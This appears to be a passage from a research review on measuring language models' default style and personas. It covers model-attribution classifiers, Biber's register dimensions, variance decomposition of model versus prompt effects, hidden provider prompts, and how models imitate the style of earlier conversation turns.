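Sun and colleagues' 91.4% doesn't conflict with Armstrong's 53.1%, because Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the paraphrases. A classifier trained only on originals shows whether the clues it learned still work after rewriting, while one trained on rewrites shows whether any consistent difference remains, including new ones that arise because the rewriting tool treats each model's text differently.

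### Where identification fails

Sun and colleagues took answers from one Llama model and changed only the sampling method. The classifier distinguished pairs of methods with at most 59.6% accuracy, and often did no better than chance. This test serves the same purpose as a same-model control pair in a blinded comparison. The low accuracy is reassuring because, if it had been 90%, a difference in sampling settings could have passed for a difference between models.

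Models from the same family are harder to tell apart than unrelated models. The classifier was 59.8% accurate with four sizes of Qwen 2.5, where guessing would give 25%. In Modarres and colleagues' two-way tests, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy was 61% for two sizes of Llama 3.1, 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% for two versions of Mistral Small. Evidently, models from the same family don't always have a similar style.

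Training two models on the same data can make their outputs much harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues took base versions of Llama and Gemma, which their classifier could distinguish 96.5% of the time, and trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The style of a model's answers can therefore depend more on the text used in this later training than on the original model.

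Detectors usually mistake Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 and two other detectors each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude. Fable correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6, the two releases before K3. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would fit this pattern, but a resemblance between texts can't prove that it did.

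A classifier also can't give the right answer if its list of candidates doesn't include the right model. At best, it can pick the candidate whose writing is most similar. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the classifier could choose only GPT, Claude or Gemini, and it assigned 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. Fable, which had no list to choose from, usually named the right lab for the same model.

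Classifiers are also less accurate on versions released after the ones they were trained on. Ko and colleagues trained Sun and colleagues' classifier on text by five versions, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different model family. It named the right family for 99.6% of new texts by those versions but only 72.0% of texts by later ones. Accuracy fell much less, to 95.0%, when the texts covered new subjects and the system prompt included a persona. Ko and colleagues' own method learns to predict each family's text and picks the family whose predictions fit best. It was more accurate on the later versions, at 84.3%, but it also lost more accuracy there than on new subjects. So a model is recognisable partly by the style of a single release. Even Fable named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually choosing an older model from the same lab.

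Finally, some prompts leave little room for style. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which had 40 prompts for each of five tasks:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument and advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining four supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

When the user supplies the material, the models have fewer choices about content and structure. On these tasks, subtracting the average answer raised the embeddings' accuracy from 30% to 49% for rewriting and from 26% to 53% for combining notes. When combining notes, the classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 36 of Llama 4 Maverick's, but no more than 16 from any other model. Those two models may be distinctive, or the classifier may have assigned most of the doubtful answers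 to them.

Accuracy also falls when the text is shorter. For the most heavily altered answers, it was about 50% with the full text but only 22% to 27% with 50 words. The last 50 words gave higher accuracy than the first 50. Researchers studying default character should therefore ask for advice, stories and explanations, and should not expect much from requests to edit a paragraph.

### Measuring style on dimensions with names

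A classifier can identify a model correctly without giving a useful description of its style. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, instead score texts on a few dimensions whose meanings they already know. The best-known set comes from Douglas Biber, who in 1988 analysed 67 features of English grammar and vocabulary and grouped those that tend to occur together into six dimensions.

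Biber's first dimension runs from "involved" to "informational". Involved text, such as conversation, has many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs of thought such as "believe". Informational text has more nouns and longer words. A text's score on a dimension is

D = Σ z<sub>+</sub> − Σ z<sub>−</sub>

where z is how far a feature's frequency lies from the average, in standard deviations. The features typical of one end count as positive and those typical of the other end as negative. Suppose a text is 1.5 standard deviations above average for second-person pronouns, 1.0 above for present-tense verbs and 0.5 below for word length. On these three features alone, its score is 1.5 + 1.0 − (−0.5) = 3.0, towards the involved end.

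The friendly sourdough answer would probably score as more involved than the plain one because it addresses the user directly and asks a question. But both answers are far too short for a reliable score. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measurements become stable at about 400 tokens, roughly 300 words.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares continuations of human texts by 16 models with what the human authors wrote next. The models received the first 500 words of each text and were asked to continue in the same style. Most models moved towards the informational end of the first dimension. All of them made their references more explicit, relying less on the reader to know the situation. Their writing was much closer to the human texts in how narrative it was.

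*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found, in contrast, that ChatGPT tended to avoid narrative and that its writing varied less between types of text than human writing did. Milička and colleagues' models had 500 words of a story to imitate, which may explain why they had less trouble with narrative. Nieth and colleagues described the situation to seven open models instead of giving them a text to continue, and found that the model closest to human writing depended on the type of text.

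When Milička and colleagues grouped models by their scores on all six dimensions, models from the same company usually did not end up together, and Claude models were mixed in with GPT and Gemini models. Sun and colleagues' classifier, however, could tell any two of its five chatbots apart at least 97% of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the clues that identify a model may have little to do with whether its writing is broadly conversational or informational.

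The dimensions can also show the effect of a prompt. With a long system prompt copied from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with a short prompt. The researchers had to put the instruction to continue the text in a different place in each condition, so the system prompt may not account for the whole change. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect.

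### A recognisable text is not yet a persona

Many of the clues that software uses to identify a model are details of punctuation and word frequency, which don't show a reader whether the model is patient, cheerful or blunt. When Desai and colleagues asked their detectors to explain their choices, the detectors associated GPT with curly quotation marks and a missing comma before the last "and" in a list, and Claude with spaces around its dashes. In Sun and colleagues' data, Claude used common words such as "the" and "of" less often than the other chatbots did.

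The detectors also cited clues closer to personality, describing Claude's texts as drily witty and charitable towards opposing views, GPT's as careful to hedge, and Gemini's as full of intensifiers and clichés. Three detectors gave broadly similar descriptions, but they may have learned the same opinions about each lab from the internet. A model that is witty in stories and op-eds also won't necessarily be witty when answering a question about a tax form.

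*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) argues that models have no ego but do have regularities of style that come from training. A persona, in the sense of the impression a text makes on readers, doesn't require an ego, but readers do have to notice something. A researcher could test whether readers notice the clues a classifier relies on by editing them out and showing judges both versions. If changing the dashes and commas makes the classifier fail but leaves the judges' ratings of warmth the same, those clues were not part of the persona.

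She could also ask how much of a model's recognisability comes from traits people can name. VibeCheck used ten named traits to pick out Llama's answer in 80% of pairs, while Sun and colleagues' classifier was 97.2% to 99.9% accurate at telling two chatbots apart. The two studies used different models and prompts, and VibeCheck recorded only which answer had more of each trait, not how much more, so the gap in accuracy may not mean that named traits miss a lot.

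Modarres and colleagues' 25 counts of layout and punctuation, all easy to name, gave an accuracy of 52.4%, compared with 81.4% for all their measurements together on the same answers. But punctuation habits, such as the use of commas or spaced dashes, are not personality traits. A better test would score one set of answers on traits such as warmth, humour and caution, and train a text classifier on the same set. If the trait scores identified the model 80% of the time and the classifier 97%, the extra 17 points would come from habits missing from the list of traits, errors in the trait scores, or details that no reader would notice.

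## How much variation comes from the model and how much from the prompt

A researcher who has run several models under several prompts may want to know which matters more for how friendly an answer sounds. Variance decomposition expresses this in percentages. It takes the total variation in the scores and divides it between the model, the prompt, particular combinations of the two, and repeated answers. The usual formula is

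Y<sub>mpr</sub> = μ + α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>p</sub> + (αβ)<sub>mp</sub> + ε<sub>mpr</sub>

where Y<sub>mpr</sub> is the score of model m's answer to prompt p on run r, and μ is the average of all scores. α<sub>m</sub> is how far model m tends to be above or below that average, and β<sub>p</sub> is the same for prompt p. (αβ)<sub>mp</sub> is the interaction between model and prompt, and ε<sub>mpr</sub> is within-model variation. If the four parts are independent, their variances add up, so the model's share is

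σ²<sub>model</sub> / (σ²<sub>model</sub> + σ²<sub>prompt</sub> + σ²<sub>interaction</sub> + σ²<sub>within</sub>)

In the invented friendliness results from the crossed design, one model averaged 5 points above the overall win rate and the other 5 points below. One instruction averaged 20 points above it and the other 20 points below. The interaction added or removed 5 points in each cell. Squaring these differences gives variances of 25 for the model, 400 for the instruction and 25 for the interaction. The instruction accounts for 89% of the total, and the model and the interaction for about 6% each. These shares leave out within-model variation because the table held only averages.

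### Uses for a plastic bottle

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* applied this formula to 12,000 answers from 12 models. All ten prompts asked for uses for a plastic bottle. Software counted the ideas and scored their originality from 1 to 5.

| | Model | Prompt | Interaction | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 41% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
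| Number of ideas | 51% | 4% | 11% | 34% |

The prompt explains little of the variation in the number of ideas, probably because no prompt asked for more or fewer. Without such an instruction, Gemini 3 Pro listed about 14 ideas on average, while GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 listed more than 150.

The prompt's 36% share of the variation in originality came mostly from a few of the ten prompts. Originality rose when the prompt told the model that it was "the most creative person on the planet", suggested thinking across fields such as art and survival, or warned against generic ideas. Four other prompts changed only the phrasing, the formatting rules, the order of information or the spelling, and scored about the same as the plain version. A researcher who had tested only those four and the plain version would have concluded that the prompt has little effect on originality.

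The persona prompt increased the variance between models from 0.037 under the plain prompt to 0.112. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the persona but as low as 11th with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with all ten prompts. The persona barely changed Llama 3.3 70B's outputs.

### Four versions of a working day

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found a very different split. They asked seven models to describe a typical working day in the first person, either with no persona instruction or with one describing a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits. Each persona came in three wordings. With 50 runs per combination, this produced 3,473 stories. Three language models then rated how strongly each story showed ADHD traits, from 0 to 36, without seeing the persona instruction.

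The persona explained 89.5% of the variance in these ratings, the model 2.6% and the wording 0.6%, which left 7.2% unexplained. The average rating was 0.4 for the low persona, 15.6 for the moderate one and 20.0 for the high one. Stories written with no persona averaged 2.2.

The three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, had all written some of the stories, so it was useful to check their ratings against people's. Five psychologists rated 20 stories without knowing which persona lay behind each. Their average ratings agreed closely with the judges', at 0.95 where 1 is perfect agreement (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.99). But these stories came from only two models, and most of the stories differed widely in severity. The check is therefore good evidence that the judges could tell a mild persona from a severe one, but weaker evidence that they could measure a small difference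 between two models.

The seven models differed noticeably, even though the model accounted for only 2.6% of the variation. Under the moderate persona, Claude's stories averaged 10.0 and GPT 5.1's averaged 18.6. Llama's stories averaged only 16.5 under the *high* persona, so a reader who didn't know the instructions would have placed GPT 5.1's moderate character above Llama's severe one.

The 2.6% leaves out some of that difference because the formula in *Stable Personas* had no interaction term. The models were nearly level on the low persona, where almost every story scored close to zero, and far apart on the moderate one. Without an interaction term, this variation in the gap between models is counted in the unexplained 7.2%, together with the variation between runs. The formula also understates the effect of wording. Describing the traits with numerical ratings instead of sentences lowered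 the moderate persona's average from 17.6 to 13.4 but raised the high persona's from 19.9 to 20.7, and these opposite effects partly cancel out when each wording's scores are averaged across personas.

### Eighteen turns later

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, in which a neutral partner asked simple follow-up questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model playing the persona filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself, and the judges rated the conversation so far.

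| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Judges, turn 6 | Judges, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The models' self-descriptions stayed the same while the stronger personas faded from their writing. These self-reports are weak evidence of a stable persona, because the instruction was still in the model's context when it answered the questionnaire. They can also differ greatly from what a reader sees. With no persona, the models gave themselves about 15 points for traits that the judges hardly noticed.

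The fading varied a lot between models. Ratings of the high persona fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, 4.8 for Llama and 1.6 for Claude. Some of the drop may not be a loss of character, because the conversation may have moved to topics where the persona showed less, and the judges may have treated longer transcripts differently. Agreement between the judges did fall, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

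The turn accounts for only 1.3% of the variance in the judges' ratings, even though the high persona lost a fifth of its strength over the conversation. The figure is low because this decline is small compared with the distance between the personas, and slight rises for the low persona and for no persona offset part of it.

### Why the model explains 41% in one study and 2.6% in the other

Both figures can be right, because a share depends on everything else that varied. Suppose there is no sampling noise, and Model X always scores one point higher than Model Y. Three personas change either model's score by −10, 0 and 10 points. The models lie half a point above and below their average, which is a variance of 0.25. The variance of the personas is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 66.7, so the model's share is

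0.25 / (0.25 + 66.7) = 0.4%

Now replace the personas with milder ones that change the score by −1, 0 and 1. Their variance is 0.67, and the model's share becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.67) = 27%

X is one point ahead of Y under every persona in both cases, so the difference in character is equally stable, and only the choice of personas has changed. The percentages also depend a little on the method of calculation. Software that treats the models and personas as samples from larger populations would estimate 0.5% and 33% from the same numbers.

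The personas in *Stable Personas* were like the first set in that their instructions specified different levels of the traits the judges were rating, from almost none to severe. Most of the plastic-bottle prompts were similar to one another, and none specified how original the responses should be.

An overlapping team later used nearly the same design with less varied personas, and the shares of variance reversed. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) had six models play five patients from published case studies and fill in a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 6. The model explained 49% of the variance and the patient 14%. The real patients' scores had ranged from 2.64 to 5.25, but the models played them all as severely ill, with averages between 4.92 and 5.48, so the questionnaire barely distinguished the five personas.

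Four of the models also played a healthy 25-year-old woman, with average scores between 0.00 and 0.27. Haase and colleagues left her out of the decomposition, but their published averages are enough to calculate how including her would change it. For those four models, with the fullest patient descriptions and ignoring variation between runs, the model accounts for 34% of the variation across the five patients and 1% when the healthy woman is added as a sixth character. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models falls only slightly, from 0.59 points to 0.49.

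The healthy persona also hid almost all of the difference between the models' defaults. When the four models answered the same questions about food with no persona, GPT 5.4 averaged 0.17, Claude 2.59, DeepSeek 4.33 and Gemini 5.45. The standard deviation between models was 2.30 without a persona and 0.11 with the healthy one. In the plastic-bottle study, by contrast, the creative persona roughly tripled the variance between models. The no-persona scores are an imperfect measure of default character because the questions mentioned pizza and leftover cake, which may have suggested an eating problem, and because GPT 5.4 typically replied that it had no body and scored itself zero.

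### One experiment, several answers

The shares can differ just as much within one experiment, depending on the trait. The eating-disorder questionnaire has four parts, and Haase and colleagues decomposed each of them:

| Part of the questionnaire | Model | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary restraint | 13% | 47% |
| Eating concern | 54% | 9% |
| Weight concern | 55% | 5% |
| Shape concern | 66% | 3% |

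The models matched how strictly each patient dieted to the case, but gave nearly all of the patients extreme worries about their bodies. The persona would therefore have seemed to matter most if only dieting had been measured, and the model if only body worries had been.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gave models ideological personas and varied what users revealed about their identity and opinions. Measured from the same answers, the persona explained much of the variation in the models' political stances, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could shift them. Whether the persona "controls" the model therefore depends on which outcome the researcher measures.

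How much variation an instruction explains also depends on what else varies in the prompt. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 hold short conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate its personality. An instruction to be open-minded and curious explained 73% of the variance in rated openness when the researchers also varied whether the model wrote emotionally or rationally. It explained only 25% when they instead varied whether the model was chatting, selling electronics or shopping for them. The role itself explained 42%, since a conversation about buying electronics offers less room for curiosity. Part of the drop occurred because the instruction's effect differed between roles, an interaction that explained 12% of the variance.

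The instruction with the larger effect also differed by trait. In the conversations where the writing style varied, style explained 64% of the variation in rated conscientiousness, while the instruction to be conscientious explained 7%. For neuroticism, the personality instruction explained 73% and style 7%. The experiment used only one model, so it didn't measure how much the choice of model matters.

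The closest evidence on wording comes from *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which measured seven linguistic features in three samples from each of many personas. On average, the persona explained about 50% of the variance in Qwen3-4B's writing but 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her's. The rest was variation between samples with the same persona. The share due to the persona therefore depends partly on the model, and an average over several models would hide this.

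The judge can be another large source of variation. When models from several companies scored the same texts for *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), differences between the texts explained only 34% of the variance on average. Consistent differences between the scoring models explained 33%, and 32% came from models disagreeing about particular texts. For "integrity", which leaves a lot to interpretation, the texts explained just 13%. The share could easily be as low for "warmth". A study with a single judge can't detect variation between judges, because that judge's tendencies affect every score.

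### Removing the persona

A variance share also can't show whether a persona was needed for a particular response, because a model told to be patient may have been patient anyway. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* by removing the persona and checking what changed.

One study turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds and had six models play the characters. At each of 3,846 decisions, the same model chose again without the persona, given only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge labelled both actions on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force or deception, without knowing which version produced which action. The judge also read the persona and decided which labels would suit the character, without seeing what the character had done.

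In about three out of four decisions, the model's default choice already suited the persona. In fewer than one in five, the persona both changed the label and produced a suitable action. When the default didn't suit the character, it was usually too cautious. The characters still described themselves correctly in interviews, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, but a character's interview score did not predict how much the persona changed its choices.

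This measure depends on the choice of personas too, since pirates would presumably depart from the default more often than librarians. The five labels also ignore style, so a rude refusal and a polite one can get the same label, and the persona may have changed the tone of far more than a fifth of the actions. A second attempt with the same persona might sometimes have got a different label by chance. But the same method would work for friendliness. A judge would compare answers with and without the persona instruction, and pairs from two runs with the same instruction would serve as a control.

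### What to report instead of one percentage

No single percentage measures how stable a model's character is. A researcher studying default character should first report the differences between models with no persona instruction, in scale units and with a margin of error. She should then report the same differences under each persona, so that readers can see whether they persist, shrink or reverse. In both versions of the toy case, the gap would be one point under every persona, so readers would not conclude that character is less stable in one version than in the other.

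If she wants a summary as well, it makes sense to leave out the prompt's main effect, since an instruction that makes every model warmer by the same amount doesn't alter the differences between them. One suitable measure is

σ²<sub>model</sub> / (σ²<sub>model</sub> + σ²<sub>interaction</sub>)

This is the expected correlation between the models' average scores under two prompts of the kind tested. It is 1 in both versions of the toy case. The creativity study's figures give 0.77 for originality and 0.83 for the number of ideas, so the differences between models mostly carried over from prompt to prompt. Estimating it requires several answers per model and prompt, and a formula that separates the interaction from the variation between runs. It still depends on the models and prompts chosen, and it would not show that Grok's rank ranged from first to 11th.

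Researchers who report shares of variance should also report the variances themselves. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 chatbot answers about 20 brands in eight languages. Leaving out English cut the share of variance due to language from 26.5% to 5.1%. The share due to brand rose from 1.5% to 2.2%, even though the variance between brands fell by 47%, because the total variance fell further. Leaving out any other language hardly changed the result. A researcher can run the same check on personas by leaving out one at a time.

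*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that adding test items, prompt wordings and repeated answers reduces the error from each. But more data from one judge at one temperature doesn't show what results a different judge or temperature would have given. To find out, the researcher has to try some alternatives and report those results next to the main one.

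She can also report stability separately for each model and trait. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did this for survey questions about values, which they put to 12 models under 30 system prompts that differed in tone and phrasing. For each model and question, they calculated

(σ<sub>seed</sub> + σ<sub>prompt</sub>) / σ<sub>culture</sub>

where σ<sub>seed</sub> is the standard deviation over repeated answers, σ<sub>prompt</sub> is the standard deviation over the system prompts, and σ<sub>culture</sub> is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. Above 1, a model's own fluctuations are larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases. On a map of cultural values, a change of tone in the system prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved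 Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.1.

For friendliness, the same ratio would show which models have a recognisable default tone and which mostly take their tone from the prompt. Like the percentages, though, it depends on which models are in the study. Adding one unusually rude model would increase the spread between models and make all the others look steadier, so the three standard deviations should appear alongside the ratio.

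## Personas set by instruction, by training and by earlier conversation

A model that sounds cheerful may be following an instruction, matching the tone of the earlier conversation, or showing a habit from its training. A single answer looks the same in all three cases, so to identify the cause, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other two fixed. This is difficult because the researcher may not know all the text the model was trained on or prompted with.

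### What survives an instruction

One-word answers are too short to have a tone, so they are useful for finding out what an instruction leaves unchanged. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models from their answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". The requests come from an earlier survey, *The One-Word Census* (2026), which gave each one to every model eight times without a system prompt. Models mostly give the same popular answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. For example, where most models say "lavender", one may keep saying "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground.

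Parikh's software counts how often each model gave each answer. It then scores a new set of answers against every model's counts:

Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how many times the model gave that answer before, N is how many times it answered that question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single new answer from ruling a model out. The model with the highest total is chosen.

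Suppose V is 10, and Model X said "petrichor" in five of its six earlier answers while Model Y never did. The estimated probability that a new answer is "petrichor" is then 5.1 / 7 = 73% for X and 0.1 / 7 = 1.4% for Y, so the word is 51 times as likely under X as under Y. If both models always name an apple when asked for a fruit, that question doesn't help to tell them apart.

Given one answer to each of 40 questions, the software picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of tests, where guessing would succeed in 1.1%. Parikh then asked 14 of the models 31 questions under three conditions: with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant." and with "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." The counts for all 94 candidates still came from answers without a system prompt.

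| System prompt | 10 questions, asked twice | 20 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Helpful assistant | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| Ava | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

The drop from 98% to 86% doesn't mean that the models became more alike when they played Ava, because the software was still relying on counts collected without the Ava prompt. A classifier trained only on original answers has the same problem when it is tested on rewritten ones. Counts collected under the Ava prompt might identify the models just as well. Ava is also a very mild persona, and an instruction to answer as a pirate would presumably change more of the words. The differences that remain under the Ava prompt are in word choice, which, like punctuation habits, may not be part of a persona.

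Adding an instruction may obscure a chatbot's other instructions more easily than it obscures which model wrote the output. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) tried to detect from outputs alone whether two chatbots shared a system prompt. According to Parikh, adding one sentence about tone cut the detection score on short, structured outputs from 0.978 to 0.547.

### Text that the provider adds

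Parikh's main tests used no system prompt, but some of the models evidently received extra text anyway. Providers charge for every input token, so a user can detect added text from an unexpectedly large bill. Providers billed the question "What is today's date?" as 12 input tokens for GPT-4o, 90 to 93 for Kimi K3, 243 for Palmyra X5 and 1,247 for Grok 4.7.

Differences in how models split text into tokens can't explain a hundredfold gap in token counts. Grok 4.7's surplus was also the same for every message, and the service reused most of it from one call to the next, so the added text was probably fixed. Outsiders can't read that text, which could be a list of safety rules, a description of a witty personality or both.

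Billing may not show all the text added to a request. Five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, gave the correct date although their bills showed no extra tokens. A model can't learn today's date from its training, so the date must have reached them some other way. All these requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, so OpenRouter rather than the developers may have added some of the text.

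Open models also vary between hosts. *AgentProv* (2026) examined 75 endpoints, each one provider's version of an open model, and found that token counts at 44% of them differed from what the model's official template would produce. At nine endpoints, the count was too high by a constant amount, which the paper attributed to hidden prompts. In Parikh's audit, 19 of 95 endpoints charged for more tokens than other hosts of the same model did. When Parikh sent a system prompt, the surplus remained at two of these endpoints but almost disappeared at a third, which suggests that the third host has a default prompt that the user's prompt replaces.

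A model can therefore still have instructions when the system prompt is left empty. Sending every model the same neutral line is probably safer, since it replaces at least some of the hidden defaults. But the neutral line is also an instruction, and "You are a helpful assistant." lowered identification by nine points in the test with 31 questions asked twice.

The reasoning setting also matters. When Parikh turned off reasoning for Kimi K2.5, answers from three hosts matched the record of its predecessor, Kimi K2, better than Kimi K2.5's own.

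One endpoint listed as Llama 4 Maverick was serving the wrong model. Its answers matched Gemma 4's, it usually called itself Gemma 4 when asked, and its billed token counts were exactly Gemma 4's. The provider maintained that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick were billed at that endpoint's rate. A blinded comparison run through OpenRouter that day could have attributed Gemma 4's personality to Maverick.

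Parikh concludes that such a profile describes "a model as served", and the same is true of a model's default character. A researcher can fix the host, record the token counts and ask for the date, but she can't confirm that a closed model received no instructions besides her own. With an open model, she can run the weights herself and see the whole prompt.

### Adjectives and speech habits

Even when the researcher writes the whole prompt, a persona's effect depends on how she describes it. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had models play customers contacting a company's automated support agent. They described each of eight personas, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in two ways.

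The conventional description of the anxious inquirer had adjectives ("hesitant", "apologetic"), a sentence about the character, some motives and a few example phrases. The other description set levels for eight speech habits, including questions, hedging, politeness, filler words and capitals, and added a backstory, an emotional profile and rules about what the character must and must not do.

The software tested whether the personas sounded different by comparing short strings of characters in every pair of conversations. The score is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas.

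| Model playing the customer | Conventional description | Speech habits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 |

With the conventional description, the personas were almost indistinguishable by this measure. Describing speech habits separated them moderately for the OpenAI and Claude models but made almost no difference for Google's. More capable models weren't necessarily better at adopting personas, since the separation increased more for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Claude Opus 5.

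Scores below 0.5, which imply that a persona resembled the others more than itself, are probably a result of the study's design. Each persona went through each scenario once, so two conversations by the same persona were always about different problems, while two by different personas were sometimes about the same one. Shared topics would make conversations by different personas look more alike. Personas with no difference in style would therefore probably score a little below 0.5, and the conventional descriptions may have had slightly more effect than the table suggests.

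The speech-habit description changed several things at once, so Konnelly and colleagues removed the rules and tested GPT-5-mini again. The model scored 0.45 with the conventional description, 0.52 with speech habits but no rules, and 0.65 with both. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the rules, some of which told the model not to behave like an assistant. The second measure was whether personas with a higher specified level of a feature actually showed more of it. But on that measure, about 70% of the gain remained without the rules.

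The largest gains were in features that assistants normally avoid, such as internet abbreviations and words in capitals. Politeness barely changed because the models were already polite. An instruction like "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" may likewise have little effect because it describes something close to the default. Personas defined by what they leave out, such as the busy multitasker, remained hard to distinguish.

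The more distinct customers did not always sound more natural. Models tended to show hesitation by starting a sentence with "um" and politeness by repeating "Thank you so much!" The study was a pilot with only five conversations per persona for each support agent and description, so the differences between models are more reliable than any single score. Still, if two models sound alike when given a one-line persona, the researcher should try a more specific description before concluding that neither can play the persona.

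People also reveal their own style in what they type, and a model might copy it without being told to. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*. They had 81 people write notes for personal texts such as wedding vows or an apology, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned the notes into drafts. Drafts from one person's notes were not significantly more alike in style than drafts from different people's notes (p = 0.70). But the notes could be as short as 30 characters, and a model might pick up more from a long message.

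The participants then edited the drafts to sound like themselves. According to software that measures similarity of style, the edited texts became more like each person's own writing but remained closer to the model's. Yet the participants rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as texts they had written alone. They may not have noticed the model's remaining habits, or the software may have measured habits that they didn't consider part of their style.

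### Continuing another model's conversation

The notes in that study came from the user. Earlier assistant replies can have a much clearer effect, even if another model wrote them. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) took conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol had written the first four replies, and had a different model write the fifth. A classifier trained to recognise 11 models then estimated the probability that the fifth reply came from the model that wrote the first four.

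These replies scored 6.52 points closer to the first model on a log-odds scale than the second model's replies in its own conversations. This multiplies the classifier's odds for the first model by about 680 (e<sup>6.52</sup>), but it isn't a complete change of identity. In a related test, original replies by the two models differed by 15 to 24 points on the same scale, so the shift probably covered between a quarter and just under half of the distance.

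Tian registered nine predictions in advance about what caused the shift, and eight held up. The most informative tests changed the earlier replies while keeping the user's next message the same:

- When another model restated the replies in its own words, the shift shrank by 2.73 or 4.33 points, depending on which model did the restating.
- When a third model's style replaced the original one, the new reply moved towards the third model by 1.96 points, or 1.14 under a stricter check of the rewrites.
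- Removing headings, bold type and other formatting accounted for 63% of the shift when the second model was a smaller one from the same company, but only 23% for open models that Tian ran locally.

The second result is the best evidence that models imitate style in particular, because a reply influenced only by content would not have shifted towards a model that supplied only the style. Copying whole phrases doesn't explain the shift either. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also appeared in the earlier conversation, and masking them made no difference.

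The imitation was still measurable six turns later. Software that saw only the second model's replies could identify which of ten models had written the earlier conversation 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Some models changed much more easily than others. When Tian reversed the order, Claude Sonnet moved 3.98 points towards an open model's style and GPT-6.1 Sol moved only 0.21, while open models moved between 6.8 and 12.9. Most of the conversations used scripted user messages. With messages from real users, the shift was about half as large or less in two of the four pairs tested.

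Agents pick up work habits as well as style. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model take over a series of shopping or travel-planning tasks from another. In the shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model changed in the opposite direction after inheriting the larger one's history. Replacing the history with summaries reduced the effect.

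In a side-by-side comparison with several turns, evaluators may give both models the same conversation to continue so that the comparison is fair. If Model X wrote that conversation, Model Y will partly imitate X, and the two will look more alike than they are. Suppose judges find X friendlier than a fixed reference in 70% of pairs and Y in 40% when each continues its own conversation. If Y rises to 55% when it continues X's conversation, the difference shrinks from 30 points to 15, although neither model's weights have changed.

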